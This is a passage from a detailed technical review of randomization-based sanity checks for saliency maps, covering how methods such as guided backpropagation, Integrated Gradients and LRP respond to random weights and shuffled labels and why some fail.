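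For example, suppose one map has stripes of −1 and 1 in a window, and the other has the same stripes at half the strength, −0.5 and 0.5. Both means are 0, the variances are 1 and 0.25, and the covariance is 0.5, so the SSIM is about 2 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.8. If the signs of the second map's stripes are swapped, the SSIM is about −0.8.

The fourth score correlates the two maps' histograms of gradients (HOG), which record the directions in which brightness changes in each cell of 16 by 16 pixels. The score therefore responds mainly to outlines.

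To find the score for unrelated maps, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four scores were within 0.002 of zero, and for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input they were within 0.005. A score well above zero therefore means that two maps are more alike than a map and noise are. But both maps in the test come from the same photograph, so they may share its outlines for reasons unrelated to the weights. The researchers didn't set a numerical threshold for passing.

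### Results for photographs and small images

The main experiments on photographs used Inception v3, a large network trained on the ImageNet collection. It ranked the correct category among its top five for 93.9% of test photographs. The researchers randomized the network in 17 stages, one block of layers at a time. They also tested two small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits: a convolutional network (99.2% accuracy) and a multilayer perceptron (98.7% accuracy), in which every unit receives input from all units in the layer below. They trained both kinds on Fashion-MNIST too, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing.

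For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the cascade progressed, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. They report that the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM didn't change at any stage, for any network or dataset, and count both as failing. An error in their code, described below, led them to overstate this result.

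The bird was still recognizable in the Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps after several blocks had been randomized, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG scores also showed the resemblance to the original maps. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Pixels on the bird still had large attributions, but whether each one counted for or against the category was now random. Someone looking at an absolute-value map of this kind can't tell a trained network from a random one.

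The scores don't match the verdicts very well. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations for the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients coincide, so all three methods do equally well by this score. Grad-CAM and the two failing methods have the highest SSIM with their original maps, yet Grad-CAM passed. One likely reason for its high SSIM is that Grad-CAM maps have large empty areas, and the formula gives 1 for any window that is blank in both maps. The verdicts therefore rest partly on what the researchers saw in the pictures, even though the test was meant to replace visual judgement.

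The group's conclusion about the gradient also changed within a year. The earlier paper used 200 images per dataset and a single rank correlation. Its scores for the gradient and Integrated Gradients fell at first but then declined surprisingly little through the middle blocks, and the group concluded that explanations of random and trained networks were similar in general. The later paper reports the correlation with and without signs, and limits the conclusion to some of the methods.

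Randomizing one layer at a time gave similar results. The guided methods' maps hardly changed no matter which layer was randomized, and the two methods that multiply by the input still showed the object. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, confirmed the second finding on another network, VGG-19, where gradient times input showed the bird whichever layer they randomized.

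### The label randomization test

The second test compares two networks that have both been through training:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7 and another 3 the label 0.
2. Train a network with the same architecture on the shuffled labels until its training accuracy is above 95%.
3. Compute maps of the same test images with this network and with one trained on the true labels, and compare them.

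Shuffling the labels removes any connection between what an image shows and its label, so the network can reach a high training accuracy only by memorizing individual images. It does no better than guessing on new images. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test only on the small networks. The test requires training a second network from scratch, whereas the weight test needs only new random numbers.

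The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM's maps also changed and broke up into more separate patches. The signs in the maps of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients changed, but the digit was still clearly visible. The researchers think an analyst could mistake these maps for explanations of a working classifier. The effect was strongest for MNIST, where the background pixels are zero, so multiplying by the input leaves only the digit.

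Guided backpropagation did somewhat better in the label test than in the weight test, since its maps changed visibly. But for the network trained on shuffled labels, it still gave positive attributions to most of the digit, so the map looks like a sensible explanation.

A network with random weights is unlike any that people would want to explain, and a method might behave oddly on it for that reason alone. The label test is a fairer comparison because both networks have trained weights and fit their training data. They differ in whether their training labels matched the digits. However, a network that memorizes pictures of digits may still have to rely on the digits' strokes, so some similarity between the two networks' maps might be correct.

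Gupta and Arora repeated the label test with AlexNet, an older convolutional network. They trained it on shuffled MNIST labels to an accuracy above 98%, and the digit 3 was again visible in the gradient-times-input map.

### The error in the original code

In 2020, Sixt and colleagues repeated the weight test and got different maps for guided backpropagation. They confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the maps of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when early layers, those close to the input, were randomized.

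The original result should have looked suspicious, because the signal in guided backpropagation passes through the bottom weights on its way to the inputs. In the two-unit network, suppose the top weights are 2 and −0.3 and the first hidden unit's bottom weights change from 1 and 1 to 0.5 and 1.5. The method then gives 2 × (0.5, 1.5) = (1, 3), which is no longer an even map. In general, a correct program should produce a different map once the bottom layer is random, so the claim that the maps never change at any stage can't be right.

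The failure at the top of the network is real. Sixt and colleagues randomized VGG-16, another network trained on ImageNet, layer by layer from the last to the first and averaged the results over 200 photographs. When only the last layer was random, guided backpropagation's maps were identical to the originals. That layer turns the network's features into a score for each category, so a method that ignores it can't explain why the network chose one category over another.

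The correction may also weaken the bone X-ray example at the start, in which a trained network and a completely random one produced virtually indistinguishable maps. Sixt and colleagues don't discuss that example, but if it came from the same code, it may overstate the similarity. They also didn't retest Guided Grad-CAM. That method multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, so randomizing the top layers could change which region is bright, but probably not the fine detail within it.

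In their repeat of the test, methods that the 2018 paper hadn't singled out also failed. These included layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with positive contributions only, LRP's common variant with α = 2 and β = 1, and the deconvolutional network. For these methods, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the researchers had randomized some convolutional layers. For LRP with positive contributions only, randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so the researchers also compared the original with the reversed map and kept the higher score. They found the same division between methods on the network ResNet-50. The failures come from how these methods send relevance backwards, which the next section explains.

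DeepLIFT was the only method with modified backpropagation rules that passed. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 result for gradient times input, because DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same attributions as gradient times input in a ReLU network with no bias terms and a baseline of zero. The two groups seem to have used different standards. Sixt and colleagues looked for maps that ignore the later layers, which DeepLIFT's maps don't. Adebayo and colleagues also penalized methods if the object was still visible in the map after randomization.

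### New methods that pass

After 2018, researchers began to report the weight test as evidence for new saliency methods. In a typical case, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) shows the maps for a photograph of a sea lion as VGG-16's weights are randomized from the output layer toward the input. The shape of the animal disappears first and the edges later. This order is expected because the layers that respond to edges are near the input and are randomized late.

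A method can also pass these tests because of its design. Gupta and Arora start from gradient times input and compute a map for every category. They keep a pixel's positive attribution only if it is higher than the pixel's attributions for all other categories, and a negative one only if it is lower. They set all other pixels to zero. With random weights, each of the k categories is equally likely to have the highest or lowest attribution at a given pixel, so the pixel is set to zero with probability 1 − 1/k. For the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, that removes about 99.9% of the map. In the experiments, the maps were almost blank once the last layer was randomized, and the digit also disappeared in the label test.

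Gupta and Arora use the same calculation to explain why their method passes. Passing is therefore weak evidence about the trained network, because the calculation shows only that few pixels remain in the map when the network is random. They argue separately, using a simplified model and simulations, that the method keeps a significant part of the attribution in a trained network. They also call for checks that are less disruptive than randomizing a whole layer.

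Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested a method that trains a second network, the masker, to produce the map. The masker receives the activations of a ResNet-50 classifier and learns to mark a region that is enough for the correct answer, while the rest of the photograph leaves the classifier as uncertain as possible. In the weight test, the similarity of the maps fell as more layers became random. The label test gave these scores:

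| Version of the masker | Rank correlation, absolute | Rank correlation, signed | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with one fixed classifier | −0.069 | 0.037 | 0.488 | 0.001 |
| Trained with many classifiers | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.519 | 0.022 |

Phang and colleagues conclude that both versions pass. Three of the scores support this, but a HOG score of about 0.5 is far above the values for noise, so the outlines in the maps are still partly alike. The second version passes even though its designers trained it to find regions that could matter to any classifier and warn that it may be unsuitable for interpreting a particular one. It presumably passes because the masker can't find those regions when the classifier's activations no longer mean what they did during the masker's training.

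### Object detectors

An object detector assigns a category and a rectangular box to each object it finds in a photograph. A saliency map can explain either the category or one of the box's coordinates. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied the weight test to the detectors Faster R-CNN, SSD and the more recent EfficientDet-D0. The test covered guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad's averaging, on 15 images.

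Besides computing SSIM, they scored the maps of the fully random networks by eye. A method gained a point if the map's texture changed, if its range of values changed, or if the map spread over more than one object. It lost a point if the map looked like an edge drawing, if it showed artefacts such as a chequerboard, or if it still highlighted only the object in question. The opposite findings received the opposite points, and with a bonus point the highest possible total was 7.

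| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad's averaging made no difference to the scores. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. They attribute guided backpropagation's perfect score to the lack of ReLUs in EfficientDet-D0. Guided backpropagation differs from the gradient only at ReLUs, so on this detector they were testing the plain gradient. The low score for Faster R-CNN comes from a chequerboard pattern in the random network's maps, which also raised the SSIM.

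The paper contradicts itself about which combinations pass. Its discussion says that all the methods pass the weight test, but its conclusion says that the maps for SSD are insensitive to the weights and that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, even though the researchers ran the label test only on SSD. For that test, they trained one version on correct labels for images of marine debris and another on random labels with randomly shifted boxes. The two versions' maps differed in texture and strength for all methods, but for some objects they differed in no other way. Because the study used only 15 images and a scoring system based on visual impressions, it is best read as a reason to repeat the tests for each new type of model.

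### Image transformers

Many recent image classifiers are transformers, which cut a photograph into square patches, treat each patch as a token, and combine information from different patches through attention. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, designed a transformer called HiT in which the patches contribute separately to the final score, or logit. These contributions add up to the logit, so they form a saliency map without any further method. However, this design lowers accuracy. The larger version of HiT classified 75.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 81.1% for a standard transformer.

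Jeanneret and colleagues ran the cascade with the absolute rank correlation and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Both fell below 0.5 and then levelled off as further layers became random. The test shows only that the maps depend on the weights, so the researchers go too far in taking this as evidence that the maps show what the model relies on. The levelling off suggests that some similarity remains however much of the network is random.

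Other tests on transformers judged the maps only by eye. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomized the attention layers of a small transformer in four steps and found that this destroyed its maps. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports visible changes in the maps of Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method, on the widely used transformer ViT-B/16. Pictures without scores are incomplete evidence, because visual inspection and scores can disagree, as they did for Integrated Gradients.

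Two studies from 2026 give numbers, and both found some methods that kept much of their map:

- *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a transformer with a built-in map. After full randomization, the map's cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. But the rank correlation between patches had become negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is unreliable here because two smooth maps without negative values always point in roughly the same direction. Integrated Gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628.
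- *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 on ViT-B/16. With all weights random, the rank correlation was still 0.454 in size, the highest of all the methods in the comparison. On the convolutional network VGG-16, LRP's basic rule with a stabilizing constant kept a correlation of 0.341.

*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the routes by which relevance travels from the output back to the input. It treats each explanation as a set of probabilities for the possible routes and measures the distance between two such sets, from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no shared routes. This distance jumped as soon as the first layer was randomized and stayed near the value for fully random networks, even where the maps still looked alike. The backward calculation had therefore changed, but adding up the routes at each pixel hid much of the change. This doesn't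 make the maps more reliable for users, who see the maps rather than the routes.

### Results by method

The table combines the 2018 experiments with later corrections and additions. For the weight test, it lists what people saw separately from the scores.

| Method | Random weights, by eye | Random weights, by score | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Signed rank correlation near 0 | Map changes substantially |
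| SmoothGrad | – | – | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | SSIM stays high | Map breaks into more patches |
| Gradient times input | Object still visible | Signed rank correlation near 0, other scores show a resemblance | Signs change, digit still visible |
| Integrated Gradients | Object still visible | Signed rank correlation near 0, other scores show a resemblance | Signs change, digit still visible |
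| Guided backpropagation | No change when the last layer is random; original results for early layers invalid | SSIM high in the original test, which the bug affected | Map changes, but most of the digit stays positive |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change in the original test, which the bug affected | SSIM high in the original test, which the bug affected | – |
| LRP, positive contributions only | Sign of the whole map sometimes flips | SSIM near 1, allowing for flipped signs | – |
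| DeepLIFT | – | Passes by SSIM | – |
| Gupta and Arora's method | Map almost blank | – | Digit disappears |
| Phang and colleagues' masker | – | Similarity falls with each stage | Rank correlation and SSIM near 0, HOG about 0.5 |

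## Why some methods fail the tests

Methods fail the tests for different reasons. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply gradients by the image, so the image stays visible whatever the network does. Guided backpropagation partly redraws the image. LRP restricted to positive contributions loses the information from later layers on the way back to the pixels. Users can leave out the multiplication by the image, but the other two failures come from the rules that define the methods.

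### The input multiplier

Suppose the gradient at every pixel is a random number u from the same distribution. The average size of its product with the pixel's value xᵢ is

E|xᵢu| = |xᵢ| · E|u|

Bright pixels therefore get large attributions on average, and pixels with the value 0 get none. For example, take an image of four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1 and 0.8, and two random gradients:

| | First gradient | Second gradient | Absolute rank correlation |
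|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.5, −0.9, −0.6, 0.4) | (−0.8, 0.3, 0.7, −0.5) | −0.4 |
| Gradient times input | (0, 0, −0.6, 0.32) | (0, 0, 0.7, −0.4) | 1 |

The gradients are unrelated, but their products with the image rank the pixels in the same order by absolute value and differ only in sign. The same pattern appeared in the weight test on Inception v3, where the bird stayed visible while the signed rank correlation fell to zero.

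Adebayo and colleagues did the same experiment with ImageNet photographs. They multiplied each photograph by two random vectors and compared the products. The photograph dominated both products, even when the random vectors changed drastically.

A referee of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues blamed the special role these methods give to the value zero. That role makes some sense in MNIST, where zero means no stroke, but not in a photograph. The referee considered this the main reason to avoid the methods and the visible image only a side effect.

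To measure how much the multiplier (x − x′) contributes, Kokhlikyan and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients on an Inception network with and without it. They randomized the network from the output down, with ten random draws at each stage. The maps looked random from the third layer on only when the multiplier was left out. The SSIM with the original map was almost half as high without the multiplier as with it, and averaging over ten images gave similar results. The Spearman rank correlation fell close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomized, so it can't show the multiplier's effect.

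The multiplier also explains why the digits stayed visible in the label test. Without the multiplier, the maps for a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels looked random and showed almost nothing of the digit. DeepLIFT and two variants of SHAP also responded to random weights once the researchers removed their multipliers. Guided backpropagation has no multiplier, so its failure needs a different explanation.

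The drawback of removing the multiplier is that the attributions no longer add up to the change in the score. In a linear classifier with random weights, the white pixels of a digit account for the whole difference in score from a black baseline, so a map correctly shows the digit, but this isn't evidence that the network has learned to recognize digits. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing attributions both with and without the multiplier, at least for images (the multiplier matters much less for text).

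### Guided backpropagation partly redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that guided backpropagation approximately recovers the input from a network that has learned nothing. Their network has one convolutional layer, a ReLU, and a final layer that produces the logits. All its weights are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of c. The argument goes as follows:

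1. Take a small patch y of the image. A filter w is active there only if w·y > 0, which means that it points more towards the patch than away from it.
2. The active filters differ from each other in all other directions, and these differences cancel out in the average. What remains points along the patch: E[w | w·y > 0] = c·√(2/π) · y/‖y‖.
3. The gradient multiplies each active filter by its weight in the final layer. These weights are negative as often as positive, so the patch cancels out too and the sum is noise.
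4. Guided backpropagation discards the filters whose final weight is negative. All the remaining multipliers are positive, so the sum is a copy of the patch.
5. Adding up the overlapping patches gives back the image, whichever category's logit the method started from.

For example, a patch of two pixels, one bright and one dark, has the values (1, 0). Eight filters of length 1 point in evenly spaced directions, and three of them are active on this patch: (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If their final weights are 1, −1 and −1, the gradient is (−0.41, 0), a faint negative of the patch. Guided backpropagation keeps only the first filter and gives (1, 0), the patch itself. If the final weights are −1, 1 and −1, it keeps only the second filter and gives (0.71, 0.71), a poor copy. A reliably good copy needs many filters, so that their errors average out.

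The number of filters needed grows with the size of the patch. For a patch of p numbers and an error of ε, it is at most about p/ε², ignoring some slower-growing factors. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 numbers, so a few thousand filters are enough for an error of 0.1. In a fully connected network, the patch is the whole photograph, which has 150,528 numbers at 224 by 224 pixels. For the same error, the formula gives about 15 million units. Guided backpropagation can redraw photographs because each unit in a convolutional layer receives only a small part of the image.

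The experiments fit this account. Nie and colleagues gave a photograph of a tabby cat to a random convolutional network with 256 filters and to a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. The cat appeared only in the guided backpropagation map of the convolutional network. The gradient maps of both networks were noise. With a smaller photograph, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

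They also tested the deconvolutional network, which lacks guided backpropagation's check for active units. In the simple random network, it produced noise because the average over all filters is zero. When they added max-pooling, a layer that passes on only the largest value in each small area, the cat appeared. The largest value usually comes from an active unit, so max-pooling has much the same effect as the missing check. In a random VGG-16, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

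The map from a trained network shows only part of the image. The network's early filters respond to edges and similar patterns, so smooth patches activate few of them and are missing from the map. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 up to a certain layer and left the later layers random. The more convolutional layers were trained, the more of the background disappeared, but training the final dense (fully connected) layers made almost no difference. This agrees with the corrected version of the weight test, in which the map depends on early layers but not on the last one. The map does reflect which patterns the network's convolutional layers have learned to let through.

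Their mathematical argument for trained networks is weaker than the proof for random ones. They observe that two units in VGG-16's first dense layer have similar histograms of weights and conclude that the two units' maps must be almost the same. However, rearranging a unit's weights could change its map completely without changing the histogram. The case for trained networks therefore depends on the experiments.

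In one experiment, they computed maps for two randomly chosen categories on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvolutional network. In another, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, which made VGG-16 label it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed significantly, while the other two maps stayed almost the same, although a map that explains the label should change when the label does. The change in the gradient map is less informative, since gradients fluctuate under tiny changes to an image anyway.

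### Why a single random filter draws edges

Some maps look like edge drawings even though the network has random weights and the method is the plain gradient. Adebayo and colleagues derived this for a network with a single random filter of 3 by 3 weights. The filter moves across a grey image, a ReLU follows, and the score is the sum of all the outputs. Each pixel influences only the nine units whose windows contain it. If a unit is active, it adds one of the filter's weights to the pixel's gradient, and if not, it adds nothing:

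∂f/∂xᵢ = Σ (weight that connects pixel i to unit m), summed over the active units m near pixel i

The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of nine units are active, so it can take at most 2⁹ = 512 different values. In an evenly lit area, all nine units are in the same state and every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some units switch on or off and the gradient changes.

A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Let the filter have the weights −1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour. The row is dark (0.2) and then becomes bright (0.9):

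| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Input to the ReLU | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.31 | 0.52 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Gradient | 0 | −1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the two units at the edge are active, so only the four pixels around the edge have a nonzero gradient. The map therefore outlines the edge even though the filter is arbitrary.

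This doesn't work for every filter. If all the weights are positive, every unit is active wherever the image isn't black, and the gradient is the same everywhere. Nine random weights have only about a 0.4% chance of all having the same sign. A weak edge may also fail to switch any unit on or off.

The referees of Adebayo and colleagues' paper disagreed about what the example shows. One called the analysis "hand wavy" and noted that the maps don't strictly look like the output of an edge detector. Another said that a network with one convolutional layer is more or less an edge detector, so a map of edges may be a correct explanation of it. The second referee is right about this network, since the gradient is exactly the rate at which its score changes. The example still shows that edges in a map are not evidence that a network has learned anything.

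Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that the same principle applies to deeper networks. The experiments by Nie and colleagues are evidence against extending it to the plain gradient, which gave noise in random networks with many filters. The two results are compatible because the network with one filter adds up its outputs, so every signal that reaches the ReLU from above is positive. Guided backpropagation then has nothing to discard and gives the same map as the gradient. In networks with random final weights, only guided backpropagation still recovers the image.

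### How positive relevance loses the category

The version of LRP that counts only positive contributions fails because, at each layer, it multiplies a list of relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries. A long chain of such multiplications tends to produce the same result whatever the starting list.

For example, suppose every layer has two units and the matrix has the rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). An explanation of "cat" starts with the relevance (1, 0) and an explanation of "dog" with (0, 1):

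| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.9231 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.9968 |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9999 |

After three layers, the two explanations are almost identical. Changing one sign prevents this. With the rows (0.6, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the two lists stay at right angles no matter how many layers they pass through.

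Sixt and colleagues proved the general result that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. All the columns of such a matrix are multiples of a single list c, so it turns any starting relevance into a multiple of c. The theorem requires the matrices in the chain to approach a fixed limit whose columns are all non-zero, with no two at right angles. The last condition excludes cases such as the identity matrix, which passes every list on unchanged. Geometrically, the columns of the first matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication mixes them with positive weights, so the cone narrows to a line.

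The network's last layer can then change only the map's sign and the overall size of its values, and scaling removes the difference in size. This explains why randomizing the last layer of VGG-16 sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map but otherwise left it unchanged.

The theorem concerns infinitely long chains of matrices, but real networks have perhaps 16 or 50 layers. Sixt and colleagues therefore simulated chains of random non-negative matrices with layer sizes like those of VGG-16. After seven multiplications, the columns of the product agreed to within rounding error. Dense layers meet the theorem's conditions. Convolutional layers mix only neighbouring positions, so convergence across the whole image is slower. The last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 has just 7 by 7 positions, so a few layers are enough to mix them all.

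They also compared the map for the correct category with the map for a random one, using trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 networks and 200 ImageNet photographs. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converge and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP restricted to positive contributions gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

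Second, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers, using five random lists per photograph. They sent each list back through the network and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of results. Nearly all the methods with modified backpropagation reached at least 0.99. Even in a small six-layer network, the median similarity for LRP with only positive contributions was above 0.999999.

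The exceptions were DeepLIFT and LRP's basic rule, which in these networks is the same as gradient times input. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 uses negative contributions but gives them too little weight to prevent convergence. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence on VGG-16 was weaker, but the maps were noisy.

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each turn into the other. Negative relevance that passes through a negative weight becomes positive, just as reducing something harmful helps the score. To test whether this mixing prevents convergence, Sixt and colleagues changed the method so that the two kinds could no longer mix. The altered DeepLIFT converged, and was among the fastest to do so. *Playing the Network Backward* gives a related result for the plain gradient, which it writes as the difference between two non-negative totals, one for the routes through the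 network that support the score and one for the routes that oppose it. A route with two negative weights counts as support, but a rule that allows only positive weights excludes it.

Earlier attempts to make the maps depend on the category mostly changed the final layers. One variant of LRP uses the basic rule for the dense layers and a converging rule for the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, random weights made whole areas of its maps brighter or darker, but the details within those areas stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged across the whole image. Another variant subtracts the map for all other categories from the map for the chosen one. Its results differ between cat and dog, but the two maps it subtracts are nearly equal.

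The problem persists in SplitLRP, a new method that *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested on VGG-16 by randomizing the last three layers. The Spearman rank correlation with the original maps was about 1.00 and the HOG score about 0.99. Only the SSIM, at 0.45 to 0.56, showed a change. The pixels kept their order of importance, so the change must have been in how strongly the map separates them.

Sixt and colleagues suggest reasons why so few people had noticed the failure. There is no correct map to compare with, so people can blame the network for a strange explanation. Most photographs in the common datasets also show only one kind of object, so a map that ignores the category still highlights the right object. The failure may be harmless in some applications. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for instance, local details predict the disease and there is no competing category.

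### A defence: maps of the information used

The explanations so far treat guided backpropagation and LRP separately. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a single explanation for both in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They defend the methods by arguing that the maps show which information from the input the model uses, and that people have misread them as importance scores for pixels.

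Both methods, and some related ones, discard terms of the backward signal that don't match the layer's activations, so what remains resembles the activations more closely. Zheng and colleagues prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough units, any such rule approximately returns the input. This extends the result of Nie and colleagues to more methods and more kinds of random weights. Zheng and colleagues also prove that if the units' weight vectors have equal length and are at right angles to each other, a backward signal that matches a layer's activations produces a map at least as similar to the input as a random signal does. Each layer's match can therefore improve the next one's, all the way down to the pixels. Random weights don't disturb this process, so the maps change little in the weight test.

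The researchers tested this on VGG-16 by switching one layer after another, from the top down, from the gradient's rule to one of the filtering rules. The maps became more similar to the photograph with each switch. The similarity was considerably higher with random weights than with trained ones, which only roughly meet the second theorem's conditions.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the rank-1 explanation by setting most of the top layers' weights to zero instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer. The maps lost much of their content. They conclude that the rank-1 account wrongly predicts that no change to the top layers can matter. But Sixt and colleagues made a weaker claim. They found that convergence across positions is slow in convolutional layers and that the dense layers can still brighten or darken whole areas. Cutting nearly all the connections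 could also have this effect, so the experiment doesn't clearly separate the two accounts.

Zheng and colleagues show two uses for the maps as they interpret them. The first is to start the backward pass from the activations of successive layers to see what each layer lets through. Colour disappears in the lowest layers and much of the background in the higher ones. For a photograph of a magnifying glass that the network labelled "tub", the sequence shows a round drain becoming increasingly prominent.

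The second feeds the guided backpropagation map back into the network as if it were a photograph and measures how much the evidence for the answer changes. The network was a ResNet-18 that classified 92.47% of small photographs correctly. The images fell into two groups, one where the evidence stayed much the same and one where it changed a great deal, and the network made more mistakes on the second group. A large change could therefore be a useful warning sign, but feeding in the output of an edge detector instead would show whether the network's own map is needed.

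The defence holds for the claim that the maps show what gets through the convolutional layers. The partly trained networks of Nie and colleagues also support this claim, since training those layers removed the background from the maps. The claim may also explain why such maps can do well when researchers delete the brightest pixels, since those pixels feed many active units.

But "information the model uses to decide" overstates what these maps show. A random network hasn't learned to classify anything, yet its maps reproduce the photograph better than a trained network's do. Zheng and colleagues also compared maps that started from the strongest tenth of a layer's active units with maps that started from the weakest tenth. For the higher layers, the difference disappeared, so the map doesn't depend on which of those units carried the evidence. For a photograph of a husky in the snow, such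 a map could show that the outlines of both the dog and the snowdrifts reached the upper layers, but not which of them produced the answer "husky".

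## Reading the result: how the tests themselves can mislead

Some failures in the randomization tests come from the saliency methods, and others come from how researchers ran the tests. A tester chooses whether to keep the signs of the attributions, how to score similarity, which layers to randomize first and which images to use. Each of these choices can change whether a method passes.

### Signs and zeros

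Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, raised an early objection in *A Note About* (2018). They were replying to the first paper by Adebayo and colleagues, which had found the maps of trained and random networks similar. They repeated the weight test for Integrated Gradients on MNIST digits.

With a black baseline, every black pixel gets an attribution of exactly zero, whatever the network's weights are. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so any two maps of the same digit already agree on most of their pixels. If the tester also takes absolute values, all these zeros tie for the lowest rank. Suppose a share z of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other attributions are unrelated. For a large image, the rank correlation is then about

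ρ = 3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. We should therefore expect two unrelated networks to score close to 1 on MNIST.

Sundararajan and Taly tried two other ways of computing the correlation, averaging over 50 digits:

| Pixels included | Signs | Rank correlation once the network is random |
|---|---|---|
| All | Dropped | Nearly 1 |
| Only pixels that aren't black | Dropped | About 0.4 |
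| All | Kept | 0 |

The correlation of 0.4 comes from multiplying by the input. Multiplying each digit by two random lists gave products whose correlation averaged 0.424 over the pixels that weren't black. The maps from the trained and randomized networks were therefore no more alike than two meaningless maps of the same digit.

They also drew positive and negative attributions separately. In the trained network's map, whole strokes of a digit had the same sign. In the randomized networks' maps, the strokes broke up, and parts of an "8" flipped from positive to negative. The sum of the attributions also approached zero, but the maps didn't show this because the program had scaled each one to full brightness.

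The best reply is that people look at pictures rather than signed ranks. In their second paper, Adebayo and colleagues object that the digit remains visible in the picture. Sundararajan and Taly concede that people use the visualizations rather than the numbers, and that a careless visualization loses information. They also say they haven't shown the methods to be trustworthy.

Both sides can be right because they are testing different versions of the map. The signed attributions pass, while an image of their absolute values can fail. A tester should therefore test the version that users will see.

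The 0.424 also shows that zero is the wrong reference point for many scores, because two unrelated maps of one image can share much of the image's structure. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a weather model's forecasts, has a better design. It randomizes the weights with five different seeds, compares the trained model's maps with the random models' maps, and then compares both with the input. If a random model's map resembles the input, the input must be shaping the map. The spatial patterns of the maps in this study had almost nothing in common with the input.

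Scaling can distort the comparison too. Adebayo and colleagues scaled each map by its extreme values. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a map's largest value varies a lot from one map to the next. They divide each attribution by the map's root mean square instead:

aᵢ / √((1/n) · Σaⱼ²)

For example, suppose two maps have the values (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 4). Dividing each map by its largest value leaves the first three pixels at 1 in the first map and 0.25 in the second. Dividing by the root mean square instead leaves them at 1 and 0.46, so a single extreme pixel has less influence. Zero, which stands for no contribution, also stays at zero. The scaled values have no fixed upper limit, so this scaling suits comparisons better than display.

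### Why a map of pure noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues also prove that a map of random numbers gets an almost perfect score in the weight test. The proof follows from the SSIM formula, which is a product of two fractions. The first depends only on the two maps' mean values and is never larger than 1 in size. The second is

(2σ₁₂ + d) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + d)

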